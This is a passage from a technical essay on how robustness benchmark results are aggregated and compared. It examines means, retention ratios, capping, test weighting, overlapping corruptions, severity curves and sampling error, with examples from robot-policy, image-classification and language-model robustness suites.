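The denominator on the right is the same for every computer or model compared with that reference, so changing the reference rescales all the scores without changing their order. If the mean corruption error (mCE) used a geometric mean over corruptions, replacing AlexNet with ResNet-50 as the baseline could never change a ranking. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) also concludes that normalising to a baseline is "unnecessary at best", since the raw values would give the same order.

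Brandt and colleagues follow Fleming and Wallace in using the geometric mean to average rPC over nine datasets. The choice of mean also affects the ranking there. A Transformer trained on adversarial examples has the best geometric mean but would come third by arithmetic mean.

### Means that stand for something

Smith accepts that the geometric mean is consistent but calls it "consistently wrong". In the table, Computers 1 and 2 have equal geometric means, though Computer 2 finishes the two programs together in about a ninth of the time. Smith also uses one of Fleming and Wallace's examples against them, in which two programs have weights of 60% and 40%. Processor X takes 20 and 40 seconds, Y takes 10 and 80, and Z takes 40 and 20. Y is the slowest by weighted average time, at 38 seconds compared with 28 for X and 32 for Z, but the fastest by geometric mean.

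Smith argues that a summary of speed must track the total time a computer needs for the work, so times should be added before they are divided by a reference, if they are divided at all. For speeds, Smith recommends the harmonic mean, which is $N$ divided by the sum of the reciprocals. Computer 1 runs the two programs at 100 million and 0.1 million operations per second, an arithmetic mean of about 50 million. But it needs 1,001 seconds for 200 million operations, so its actual speed is about 0.2 million per second, which equals the harmonic mean.

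In robustness tests, the equivalent of total time is the number of completed tasks, the number of failures, or the total error. Chen and colleagues follow Smith's rule in LIBERO-MOR by dividing one overall success rate by another. π0.5's ratio of 0.646 means that it completes about 65 tasks under the suite's mix of stresses for every 100 it completes without stress. A geometric mean of the individual ratios can't be interpreted as a number of completed tasks in this way.

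Smith's argument assumes that the quantities can be added and that the mix of work is known. A heart-rate error in beats per minute and a tyre-temperature error in degrees can't meaningfully be added, so Brandt and colleagues must convert errors to ratios before averaging over datasets. The mix of stresses in actual use is also usually unknown, which makes an exact count of tasks completed under an arbitrary mix less useful than it seems.

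A product of ratios can represent the share of performance that remains when several stresses occur together. If each of ten faults independently leaves 95% of successes intact, about 60% survive all ten. But Windmann and colleagues' benchmark and LIBERO-MOR apply one stress at a time, so their results can't show whether losses multiply in this way.

### Errors or accuracies

The geometric mean removes the dependence on the reference, but not on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. Models P and Q, the two invented image classifiers from the previous section, show this:

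| | Gaussian noise (%) | Brightness (%) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, errors | 80 | 30 | 55 | 49.0 |
| Q, errors | 70 | 38 | 54 | 51.6 |
| P, accuracy | 20 | 70 | 45 | 37.4 |
| Q, accuracy | 30 | 62 | 46 | 43.1 |

For the same results, P has the better geometric mean error and Q has the better geometric mean accuracy. The geometric mean depends on proportional differences, and the same gap is proportionally larger between small numbers. On noise, Q's accuracy is 1.5 times P's, but its error is only an eighth lower. On brightness, P does better, and the proportional difference is larger in the errors than in the accuracies. Arithmetic means of error and accuracy always give the same ranking, because accuracy is 100 minus the error. Here, Q is ahead by one point on both.

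A geometric mean of odds gives the same ranking whether we count successes or failures. P's odds of success are 20 to 80 and 70 to 30, with a geometric mean of 0.76. Q's mean is 0.84, so Q ranks higher. Counting failures replaces each mean with its reciprocal, and Q still ranks higher because lower odds of failure are better. This method is equivalent to averaging log-odds and has the same drawbacks as using log-odds for single ratios.

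### One ratio per example

Some evaluators compute the ratio even earlier, for each test example. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) examined the performance drop rate (one minus the retention ratio) at this level in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*. They varied the questions in three datasets by changing capitalization, removing punctuation, adding typos and paraphrasing, and in one dataset they also added an unrelated passage. For each question, they compared a model's score on the original with its average score on the variants.

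A rise and a fall between the same two scores can give drop rates of very different sizes. If the score on a question falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the drop rate is 87.5%, but if it rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the drop rate is −700%. In an average, one such rise cancels out eight such falls.

If the original score is 0 and the average on the variants is higher, the drop rate is undefined, and evaluators leave the question out. With simple right-or-wrong scoring, this removes every question on which rewording helped. For example, a model might answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. When each question is reworded once, it gets ten of those 50 wrong and ten of the others right. Its accuracy is still 50%, but its average drop rate is 11%, because the ten questions it newly got right are excluded and the ten it newly got wrong are counted among the remaining 90.

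Windmann and colleagues' forecasting score begins with a ratio for each window, so it shares the first weakness. If one window's error falls from 1 to 0.1 and another's rises from 0.1 to 1, the ratios are 10 and 0.1. Their mean is 5.05, even though the total error hasn't changed.

As a replacement, Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. They divide it by π so that it runs from −1 to 1:

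$$\tilde{H} = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arcsin\sqrt{S} - \arcsin\sqrt{B}\right)$$

$B$ is the score on the original question and $S$ is the average score on its variants. The fall from 0.8 to 0.1 now gives −0.5, and the reverse rise gives +0.5. The measure is defined even when the baseline is 0, and counting failures instead of successes changes only its sign. Statisticians also have rules of thumb for what counts as a small or large h. When the original answer is right, the new measure has a correlation of about 0.995 with the drop rate.

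This measure is no longer a ratio, and it stretches the scale near 0 and 1. A fall from 1.0 to 0.9 gives −0.20, about three times the −0.06 given by an equal fall from 0.55 to 0.45.

Ackerman and colleagues average the measure in two ways, once with its sign and once without. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, books and countries, Llama3-Instruct answered 37% of the originals and 33% of the variants correctly. The signed average is −0.04, but the average size of the change is 0.15, because rewording helped on many questions and hurt on slightly more. A retention ratio of 33/37 = 0.89 leaves out most of this change, which matters to a user who asks a question only once.

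Like a retention ratio, the unsigned average can make a weak model look better than it is. Flan-T5-XXL is among the steadiest models on PopQA, with an average change of 0.06, but it answers only 13% of the questions correctly in either form.

### Capping ratios at 1

If a model does better under one stress than without it, that ratio exceeds 1 and offsets a loss under another stress in the average. For example, ratios of 1.2 and 0.8 average 1.0, as if stress had no effect. Rabanser and colleagues prevent this in their tests of software agents by capping every ratio at 1, which would lower the average in this example to 0.9.

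The cap treats lucky and unlucky results differently. Suppose stress has no effect on a model, so that its true ratio is 1, but chance moves the measured ratio up or down with a standard deviation of 0.1. The cap cuts off the lucky half of the results and keeps the unlucky half. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average capped ratio is

$$1 - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1 - 0.4\,\sigma$$

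For $\sigma = 0.1$, this is about 0.96. Adding more stress tests with the same amount of noise doesn't reduce the downward bias, because each test has the same bias. With five times as many independent runs of each test, the standard deviation falls to 0.045 and the average rises to 0.98.

The bias is smaller for models that really lose performance, since their ratios rarely reach the cap. A model with a true ratio of 0.9 and the same noise averages 0.89. The measured gap between it and the unaffected model is therefore 0.07 instead of 0.10.

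Capping each ratio at 1 biases the average downward, so a score slightly below 1 may reflect only noise. The 13 agents on the τ-bench leaderboards averaged 0.97 with failing tools, but agents unaffected by the failures would also average 0.97 if the noise in their ratios had a standard deviation of 0.075. An evaluator can avoid the bias by averaging the uncapped ratios and listing any gains separately. Capping only the overall average would reduce the bias, but it would let gains offset losses, which capping each ratio prevents.

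### When good results hide a collapse

Ratios below 1 can also offset each other. OpenVLA-OFT has a retention ratio of 0.526 in LIBERO-MOR. It keeps 0.4% of its unstressed success rate when the evaluators add irrelevant clauses to the instruction, and between 64% and 67% with the other three changes to the instruction. Adding a single clause cuts its success rate from 92.5% to 0.5%, even though the original instruction is still there. Its average for the four instruction tests is 49%, which is not close to any of the four results.

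A family of means makes it possible to choose how strongly such a collapse should count. With $r_k$ as the ratio on test $k$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The power mean gives more weight to the lowest ratios as $p$ decreases. It is the arithmetic mean at $p = 1$ and the harmonic mean at $p = -1$. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $p$ approaches $-\infty$.

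The next table compares three of these for the five models with complete published results. Each ratio is the average over a perturbation's three severities, divided by the model's unstressed success rate:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Perturbation with the lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.646 | 0.628 | 0.342 | Defocus blur |
| TBD-VLA | 0.623 | 0.609 | 0.377 | Missing readings of the robot's own position |
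| GR00T-N1.7 | 0.604 | 0.594 | 0.384 | Noisy readings of the gripper's position |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.526 | 0.418 | 0.004 | Irrelevant clauses in the instruction |
| UniVLA | 0.502 | 0.432 | 0.023 | Motion blur |

The geometric mean puts UniVLA ahead of OpenVLA-OFT, and the minimum reverses the order of the top three. The gap between the first two columns is 0.01 to 0.02 for the top three models, but 0.07 for UniVLA and 0.11 for OpenVLA-OFT, the two models that collapse on one perturbation. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which combines three measures of how efficiently organisations use AI, recommends reading such a gap as a sign that good results are compensating for a weak one.

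A single zero makes the geometric mean 0. OpenVLA-OFT avoids this in the table because of two successes in 600 episodes. If the evaluator had taken the geometric mean over all 66 combinations of perturbation and severity, without first averaging over severities, both OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 would have scored 0. π0.5 would have scored 0 because it fails every episode at the strongest defocus blur. UniVLA has no zeros and would have scored higher than both.

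*The Token Efficiency Index* replaces zeros with a floor of 10⁻⁹. The floor has a negligible effect on scores without zeros but a large effect on the others. With one zero among 66 ratios, lowering the floor from 0.001 to 10⁻⁹ cuts the score by 19%. The product of all the ratios, which Windmann and colleagues used in 2025, would be no easier to use here, because even π0.5, the best of the models, would score about 0.00004 over the 22 perturbations.

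The harmonic mean gives low ratios even more weight. OpenVLA-OFT's is 0.07, and the irrelevant clauses supply 87% of the sum in its denominator. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark in which coding agents try to make software run faster, also uses a harmonic mean, taken over the speedup ratios of 498 tasks with a floor of 0.001. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that the ten worst tasks supply between 58.5% and 82.8% of the denominator, depending on the submission. If every task had the same ratio, ten tasks would supply 2%. According to the paper, penalising severe slowdowns is a reasonable choice, but a difference in rank may come mostly from a few near-total failures.

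Smith's case for the harmonic mean rests on adding up running times, so it doesn't apply to retention ratios, whose reciprocals don't measure time or any other resource being used. A low $p$ can still suit a user who would reject a model over one kind of collapse, such as someone who wants to talk to a household robot in ordinary, rambling sentences. For that user, though, the minimum or the single test result is more direct than a mean that combines it with 21 others.

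The minimum depends on only one test. A model that kept 34% of its success under all 22 perturbations would tie with π0.5, which keeps more than half of its success under 19 of them. The minimum can also hide complete failure at one severity within a test. π0.5's 0.342 for defocus blur comes from averaging success rates of 72.5%, 27% and 0%, so the model usually succeeds under light blur but always fails under heavy blur. Windmann and colleagues' 2026 worst-fault measure also averages over severities.

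Brandt and colleagues therefore add a measure that doesn't average across conditions. For each model, they find the lowest severity at which any failure, in any sensor channel, makes the model's estimates no better than always guessing the average of the training data. If this happens at 5% of the maximum severity, some very mild fault makes the model useless, however good its mean is. The measure doesn't show how many other faults the model would withstand, so they report it alongside the averages.

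## Choosing and weighting the stress tests

A plain average gives every stress test the same weight, so each kind of stress counts in proportion to the number of tests the suite has for it. In LIBERO-MOR, ten of the 22 perturbations affect the camera image and two affect the scene. Image problems therefore make up 45% of a model's score and scene problems 9%, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. There may be more image perturbations only because they are easier to think of.

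### Equal tests or equal domains

The perturbations fall into five domains: the image, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position, its commands and the scene. If the evaluator averages within each domain first and then over the five domains, each domain counts for 20%. The table gives each model's retention ratio by domain and both overall averages, with ranks in brackets:

| Model | Image (10 tests) | Instruction (4) | Position (3) | Commands (3) | Scene (2) | Tests equal | Domains equal |
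|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.580 | 0.688 | 0.667 | 0.697 | 0.788 | 0.646 (1) | 0.684 (1) |
| TBD-VLA | 0.637 | 0.557 | 0.521 | 0.658 | 0.786 | 0.623 (2) | 0.632 (3) |
| CogACT | 0.610 | 0.587 | 0.605 | 0.607 | 0.785 | 0.621 (3) | 0.639 (2) |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 0.601 | 0.579 | 0.563 | 0.587 | 0.759 | 0.604 (4) | 0.618 (4) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.515 | 0.491 | 0.450 | 0.588 | 0.672 | 0.526 (5) | 0.543 (6) |
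| AVA-VLA | 0.538 | 0.461 | 0.419 | 0.551 | 0.683 | 0.523 (6) | 0.530 (7) |
| UniVLA | 0.395 | 0.582 | 0.557 | 0.571 | 0.695 | 0.502 (7) | 0.560 (5) |

UniVLA rises from last place to fifth, and CogACT overtakes TBD-VLA. UniVLA is by far the weakest model on images, but it keeps more of its success than OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA when the instruction, the position readings or the scene change. If the other four domains are weighted equally, UniVLA passes OpenVLA-OFT once images count for less than about 30%. Even when all five domains have equal weight, its success rate under stress is only 44%, compared with 50% for OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA.

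Weighting domains equally is no more neutral than weighting tests equally. It makes each scene test count as much as five image tests, and the result depends on how tests are assigned to domains. Chen and colleagues place changes in brightness, shadow, camera shake and camera position in the image domain, although all four act on the simulated scene according to their own list of settings. Moving them to the scene domain lowers UniVLA's average to 0.520, just behind OpenVLA-OFT's 0.522.

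The questions within a test carry weights too. In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked video models three questions of increasing difficulty about each clip. Many of the clips show driving in bad weather. On clips with artificial fog, MiniCPM-V 4.5 answers 63.3% of all questions correctly and the 8-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason2 answers 62.7%. But Cosmos-Reason2 scores higher on the easiest questions, at 77.1% to 74.1%. These questions test basic judgments, such as whether the car stopped for a red light. He and colleagues also had a language model rate how much the questions about real bad weather matter for safety, and the easiest averaged 73 out of 100 while the hardest averaged 52.

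### Tests that overlap

A suite tests fewer distinct things than its number of tests suggests if some of the tests measure nearly the same thing. LIBERO-MOR includes both motion blur and defocus blur. π0.5 keeps 34% of its success under motion blur and 34% under defocus blur. The corresponding figures are 63% and 62% for GR00T-N1.7, 69% and 68% for TBD-VLA, 30% and 38% for OpenVLA-OFT, and 2% and 23% for UniVLA. The correlation between the two sets of figures is 0.97, so the suite appears to count blur twice, although five models is a small sample.

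Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, propose a more direct check: train a network on one corruption and see whether it gets better at another. Their overlapping score for two corruptions takes four steps:

1. Train three copies of the same network. One sees only clean images, one also sees images with corruption 1, and one also sees images with corruption 2.
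2. Calculate all three networks' retention ratios on both corruptions.
3. Divide the improvement on corruption 2 that comes from training on corruption 1 by the improvement that comes from training on corruption 2 itself. Do the same in the other direction.
4. Average the two quotients, and replace a negative result with 0.

With $R_j^{(i)}$ as the retention ratio on corruption $j$ of the network trained on corruption $i$, and $i = 0$ for the network that saw only clean images, the score is

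$$O = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)} - R_2^{(0)}}{R_2^{(2)} - R_2^{(0)}} + \frac{R_1^{(2)} - R_1^{(0)}}{R_1^{(1)} - R_1^{(0)}}\right)\right\}$$

Suppose training on blur raises a network's ratio on blurred images from 0.50 to 0.90, while training on noise raises it to 0.60, a quarter of that gain. Suppose also that training on noise raises the ratio on noisy images from 0.40 to 0.80, while training on blur raises it to 0.60, half of that gain. The overlapping score is the mean of 0.25 and 0.50, or 0.375. The score is 1 for two identical corruptions and 0 if training on either one leaves the ratio on the other unchanged.

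Laugros and colleagues calculated this score for every pair of corruptions in ImageNet-C, which took thirty trained models and two weeks on one graphics processor. The corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlap considerably, and two different network designs gave very similar results. Laugros and colleagues then split the suite into the eight corruptions that overlap most, which are three noises, four blurs and pixelation, and the remaining seven. They compared a plain ResNet-50 with four versions whose training makes them more robust. The figures are corruption errors with AlexNet at 100, so lower is better:

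| Training method | Noise, blur, pixelation | Other seven | Painted border | Painted square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN (adds images in altered artistic styles) | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix (blends simple image changes) | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT (adds noise learned to be harmful) | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment (distorts images inside another network) | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

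The four methods gain between 10 and 22 points on the first group but only 5 to 10 on the second. Laugros and colleagues attribute the difference to the imbalance of the suite, because the developers of three of these methods used ImageNet-C to judge their progress. DeepAugment removes 27% of the plain network's errors in the first group and 14% in the second, so the plain network's higher error rate in the first group does not fully explain DeepAugment's larger gain there.

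Whether ANT or AugMix scores better depends on the weight given to the first group of corruptions (noise, blur and pixelation). This group has 53% of the weight in the average over all 15 corruptions, where ANT scores 63.7 and AugMix 65.5 (lower is better). AugMix overtakes ANT when the group's weight drops below one third. An evaluator who counted noise, blur and pixelation as one test each, alongside the other seven corruptions, would give the group 30% of the weight, but this would also change each method's average within the group.

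The last two columns come from corruptions outside the suite. One paints over the edge of the image and the other a square at a random position, and neither overlaps with any corruption in ImageNet-C. DeepAugment has the lowest error in both groups of the suite but the highest on both new tests, where three of the four methods do worse than plain training. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence of how well a model copes when something hides part of the picture. Such occlusion is the most damaging perturbation on average for the robots in LIBERO-MOR.

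In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), the same researchers, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, tested whether a balanced suite better predicts robustness to natural shifts. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by their overlapping scores, then drew thousands of random suites from them. For each suite, they calculated how closely 21 models' accuracy losses on it tracked their losses on five natural test sets, which included sketches and objects photographed from odd angles.

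With two corruptions from each of the six categories, the average correlation was 0.740, compared with 0.680 in the most unbalanced suites of the same size. Covering more categories also raised the correlation, from 0.668 with six corruptions from two categories to 0.716 with six from six categories. The largest balanced suites reached 0.748, while ImageNet-C and a related suite, ImageNet-P, scored between 0.65 and 0.70. These gains are modest, and ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P were better than the balanced suites at predicting losses on the newer version of ImageNet.

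### How strong the stress is

OpenVLA-OFT keeps 60.5% of its unstressed success under mild motion blur, 28.6% under medium blur and 2.2% under strong blur. Its ratio would be 0.61 in a suite with only mild blur, 0.02 in one with only strong blur, and 0.30 in one with all three. The choice of severities can also change which model scores higher. π0.5 is slightly ahead of GR00T-N1.7 under mild blur (0.670 against 0.663), but under strong blur it keeps almost nothing while GR00T-N1.7 keeps 0.558.

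Over the whole suite, the effect on the ranking is much smaller. These are the average retention ratios over all 22 perturbations at each severity, for the five models with complete published results:

| Model | Mild | Medium | Strong | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.728 | 0.656 | 0.555 | 0.646 |
| TBD-VLA | 0.681 | 0.638 | 0.550 | 0.623 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 0.656 | 0.618 | 0.537 | 0.604 |
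| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.635 | 0.526 | 0.416 | 0.526 |
| UniVLA | 0.611 | 0.492 | 0.404 | 0.502 |

The ranking is the same in every column, but π0.5's lead over TBD-VLA shrinks from 0.047 to 0.005, and π0.5 could be said to keep either 73% or 55% of its performance under stress.

The strongest setting is not equally hard in every test. At that setting, π0.5 succeeds in 74.5% of episodes with altered brightness and in none with defocus blur. *CrowdCC*, a benchmark for models that count people in photographs of crowds, sets severities more carefully than most. Hasan and Peng (2026) scale the length of its motion blur to the typical distance between neighbouring heads, and keep artificial rain and snow within the range they measured in real photographs. But they caution that their three levels rank severity only within each corruption. Blurring the far part of the scene raises the models' counting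 error by 99% on average, while a cast shadow raises it by 12%. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) adds that equal nominal levels may affect models differently.

### The area under the severity curve

Some evaluators replace the average over levels with the area under a curve, which uses the actual strength of the stress. Kunhardt and colleagues define it for attacks on image classifiers, with $f(s)$ as accuracy at strength $s$ and $a$ and $b$ as the ends of the range:

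$$R = \frac{1}{f(a)\,(b - a)} \int_a^b f(s)\, ds$$

In practice, they test a handful of strengths and join the points with straight lines. $R$ is 1 if accuracy stays at its starting level at every strength. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar area, relative to unattacked performance, for controllers that plan with a learned model of their surroundings.

LIBERO-MOR's motion blur makes a good example because its settings are lengths: 5, 9 and 15 pixels. A blur one pixel long leaves the image unchanged, so it can stand for the unstressed test. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 92.5% of episodes at 1 pixel, 56% at 5, 26.5% at 9 and 2% at 15. Its area depends heavily on where the curve ends:

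| Range of blur (pixels) | Normalised area |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.80 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.62 |
| 1 to 15 | 0.42 |
| 1 to 30, if success stays at 2% | 0.22 |

The curve's starting point matters just as much. TBD-VLA succeeds in 95.5% of episodes without blur and in 64.5 to 66.5% at all three blur lengths. The area under its curve is 0.73 if the curve starts at 1 pixel. If the curve starts at 5 pixels, the area is 1.00, because the formula then divides by the success rate at 5 pixels, where the model's entire loss has already occurred.

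The units on the axis also affect the area. If the evaluator spaces the four points evenly instead of by length, OpenVLA-OFT's area from 1 to 15 pixels rises from 0.42 to 0.47. Kunhardt and colleagues call the endpoints "an experimental choice" and warn that accuracy will approach chance if the upper one is too high. The area is still a useful summary when researchers compare models over a range they have justified in advance, such as the blur a particular camera produces at a robot's normal speed.

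### Tests that are too easy or too hard

If all models keep the same share of their performance on a test, adding it to a plain average of ratios doesn't change their order, but it moves every score and narrows the gaps. Suppose two models average 0.70 and 0.50 over ten tests. The gap between them halves if we add ten tests on which both keep all their performance (0.85 and 0.75) or ten on which both lose all of it (0.35 and 0.25).

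Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C has become too easy. Models now train on huge collections of web images, which already contain noise, blur and compression damage, so a high score may reflect familiarity rather than robustness. Their replacement uses six distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. They set the five strengths so that accuracy falls from nearly perfect to chance.

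Li and colleagues tested nine models trained on the same web data. Accuracy on the new suite had a standard deviation of about 27%, compared with an average of about 10% for other common suites. A wide spread makes it easier to tell models apart, but it doesn't show that the differences matter to users, because their cameras are unlikely to produce mosaics.

A suite's stress tests can also be too severe. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tested models that label every pixel of an image and found that one standard type of attack, at its usual strength, made almost all of them fail completely. The results were useless for comparing models, though they show that none of these models is safe against such an attack.

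### Suites that methods were developed on

Developers who want to improve a model's robustness usually leave the suite's own corruptions out of training to keep the test fair. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this may not be enough. They trained image classifiers on pictures overlaid with shifted or rotated copies of themselves. The models became much better at recognising images with motion blur, without having trained on any, because overlaid copies look a lot like blur.

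Mintun and colleagues then tried 512 combinations of training changes and measured how closely each could resemble the test corruptions in a neural network's internal representation of the images. Error tended to be lower when the resemblance was closer, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. When they mixed impulse noise with motion blur in training, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise.

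To see how methods do on unfamiliar corruptions, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new ones and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C. They chose the severities so that a plainly trained ResNet-50 would make about as many errors as before. The table compares error rates on the two suites:

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on new suite (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on new suite (points) |
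|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| SIN | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method loses part of its gain, but some lose far more. Patch Gaussian, the noise-patch method of Lopes and colleagues, keeps only an eighth of its gain. It beat AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but trails it by 0.9 on the new suite. AugMix overtakes ANT, as it did above when noise and blur had less weight.

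Five other robust models, which don't rely mainly on altered training images, showed no consistent decline on the new suite, so it is not simply harder. Its results are not conclusive, since leaving out two of its ten corruptions would reduce the gains of both AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian to 0.2 points or less. DeepAugment with AugMix has the lowest error on both suites, so at least some of the progress on ImageNet-C carries over.

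Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back some corruptions for a final test, as researchers do with data. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* that ImageNet-C has four extra corruptions for tuning, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the other 15 for this purpose. LIBERO-MOR doesn't hold back any perturbations. The seven models tested on it are older than the benchmark, so nobody can have tuned them to it. But Chen and colleagues have published the exact settings of all 22 perturbations, so future models may train on very similar ones.

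### Synthetic stress and real conditions

Most of these stress tests are synthetic imitations of natural changes. Taori and colleagues, who proposed effective robustness, doubted in 2020 that performance on such imitations carries over to natural changes. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) tested this on 1,000 real blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. But some of the same methods, such as training on more data beforehand, did not help with artistic renditions of objects. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right, because gains should carry over only to natural changes that look like the synthetic ones.

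Later evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label each pixel of a street scene. They compared the models' performance on synthetic corruptions of medium severity with their performance on real photographs taken at night or in rain, snow or fog:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
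|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicts performance in real fog better than artificial fog does, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to the real condition it represents. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. Their conclusion seems too strong for a robustness ratio. They correlated raw performance, and a model that is better in general will tend to do better on both kinds of image. Dividing by unstressed performance removes much of this general advantage, so the correlation between retention ratios could well be lower.

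In *GRAPE-Bench*, He and colleagues found that model rankings can reverse between artificial and real conditions. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beats the 8-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2 on driving videos with artificial rain, snow, darkness and fog, but loses to it on real footage of all four. The weather may not be the only cause, because the real clips come from different collections and have different questions. The real clips also have no clean counterparts, since nobody can film the same traffic with and without fog. An evaluator can therefore compare models' accuracy in real fog but can't calculate how much of its clean performance each model kept.

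Synthetic corruptions can be useful for training even when they are doubtful as a test. After He and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on their artificially degraded videos, its accuracy on the real footage rose from 76.7% to 81.1%. Some of that gain may come from practice with the style of question.

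## Sampling error and sensitivity to the choices made

Every success rate in a robustness ratio comes from a limited number of attempts, so repeating the evaluation would give a somewhat different ratio. A ranking may also depend on the evaluators' choice of measures, weights and tests, even when the sampling error is small.

### The error of a ratio

A standard error is the typical size of a result's chance deviation, and its square is the variance. If $R = S/B$ is the ratio of stressed to unstressed performance, its variance is approximately

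$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{R^2} \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{S^2} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(B)}{B^2} - \frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(S,B)}{S\,B}$$

The first two terms on the right are squared relative errors (errors as a share of the value). With these two terms alone, a relative error of 3% in $S$ and 4% in $B$ gives 5% in the ratio, since 9 + 16 = 25. The last term contains the covariance, which is positive when $S$ and $B$ tend to be too high or too low together. This happens when an evaluator picks unusually easy tasks and uses them in both runs. Part of the error then cancels in the division, so it is a good idea to use the same tasks for both.

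Franz (2007) tested this approximation on simulated data in *Ratios*. For 95% confidence intervals, it works well if the denominator's relative error is below one third. An ordinary paired bootstrap works under the same condition. The evaluator draws pairs of stressed and unstressed results at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculates the ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. Because each pair stays together, the bootstrap accounts for the covariance.

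Noisier denominators need Fieller's method, which keeps every ratio $\rho$ for which $S - \rho B$ is no further from 0 than chance would explain. If the denominator might be 0, the interval can be infinitely wide. Franz defends this odd result because the data then barely constrain the ratio, and a method that always gives finite limits can capture the true ratio far less often than its stated confidence level.

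Fieller's method is seldom necessary for retention ratios, because most models' unstressed success rates are far above 0, but it can be necessary for failure multipliers. π0.5 failed only six of its 200 unstressed episodes in LIBERO-MOR, so its unstressed failure rate has a relative error of 40%. The approximate formula gives the model's multiplier of 12.4 a 95% interval from 2.6 to 22, while Fieller's method gives 7 to 59. Even the Fieller interval is rough, because six failures are too few for the normal distribution that the method assumes.

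Chance-corrected ratios have the same problem. A model that scores 30% on a four-choice test is 5 points above guessing, and it would need to answer about 760 questions to bring the relative error of those 5 points below one third.

### The shared denominator

A chance error in a model's unstressed success rate shifts all of the model's ratios together, just as a grading error does. In LIBERO-MOR, this rate is the denominator of every ratio and comes from only 200 episodes. Adding stress tests makes only the numerator more precise.

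AVA-VLA succeeded in 95% of the 200 unstressed episodes. If episodes are independent, this rate has a relative error of 1.6%. Its success rate over 13,200 stressed episodes has a relative error of only 0.9%. Together they give its retention ratio of 52.3% a standard error of about 1 point. The table repeats the calculation for all seven models, leaving out the covariance:

| Model | Relative error, unstressed (%) | Relative error, stressed (%) | Retention ratio (%) | Standard error (points) |
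|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 64.6 | 0.9 |
| TBD-VLA | 1.5 | 0.7 | 62.3 | 1.1 |
| CogACT | 1.8 | 0.7 | 62.1 | 1.2 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 60.4 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.0 | 0.9 | 52.6 | 1.2 |
| AVA-VLA | 1.6 | 0.9 | 52.3 | 1.0 |
| UniVLA | 3.6 | 1.1 | 50.2 | 1.9 |

OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA differ by 0.3 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points, so these data can't show which of them retains more. If AVA-VLA had failed two more unstressed episodes, its ratio would have been 52.8% and it would have ranked higher. The gap between GR00T-N1.7 and OpenVLA-OFT is 7.8 points, about five times its standard error, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the split into a top four and a bottom three.

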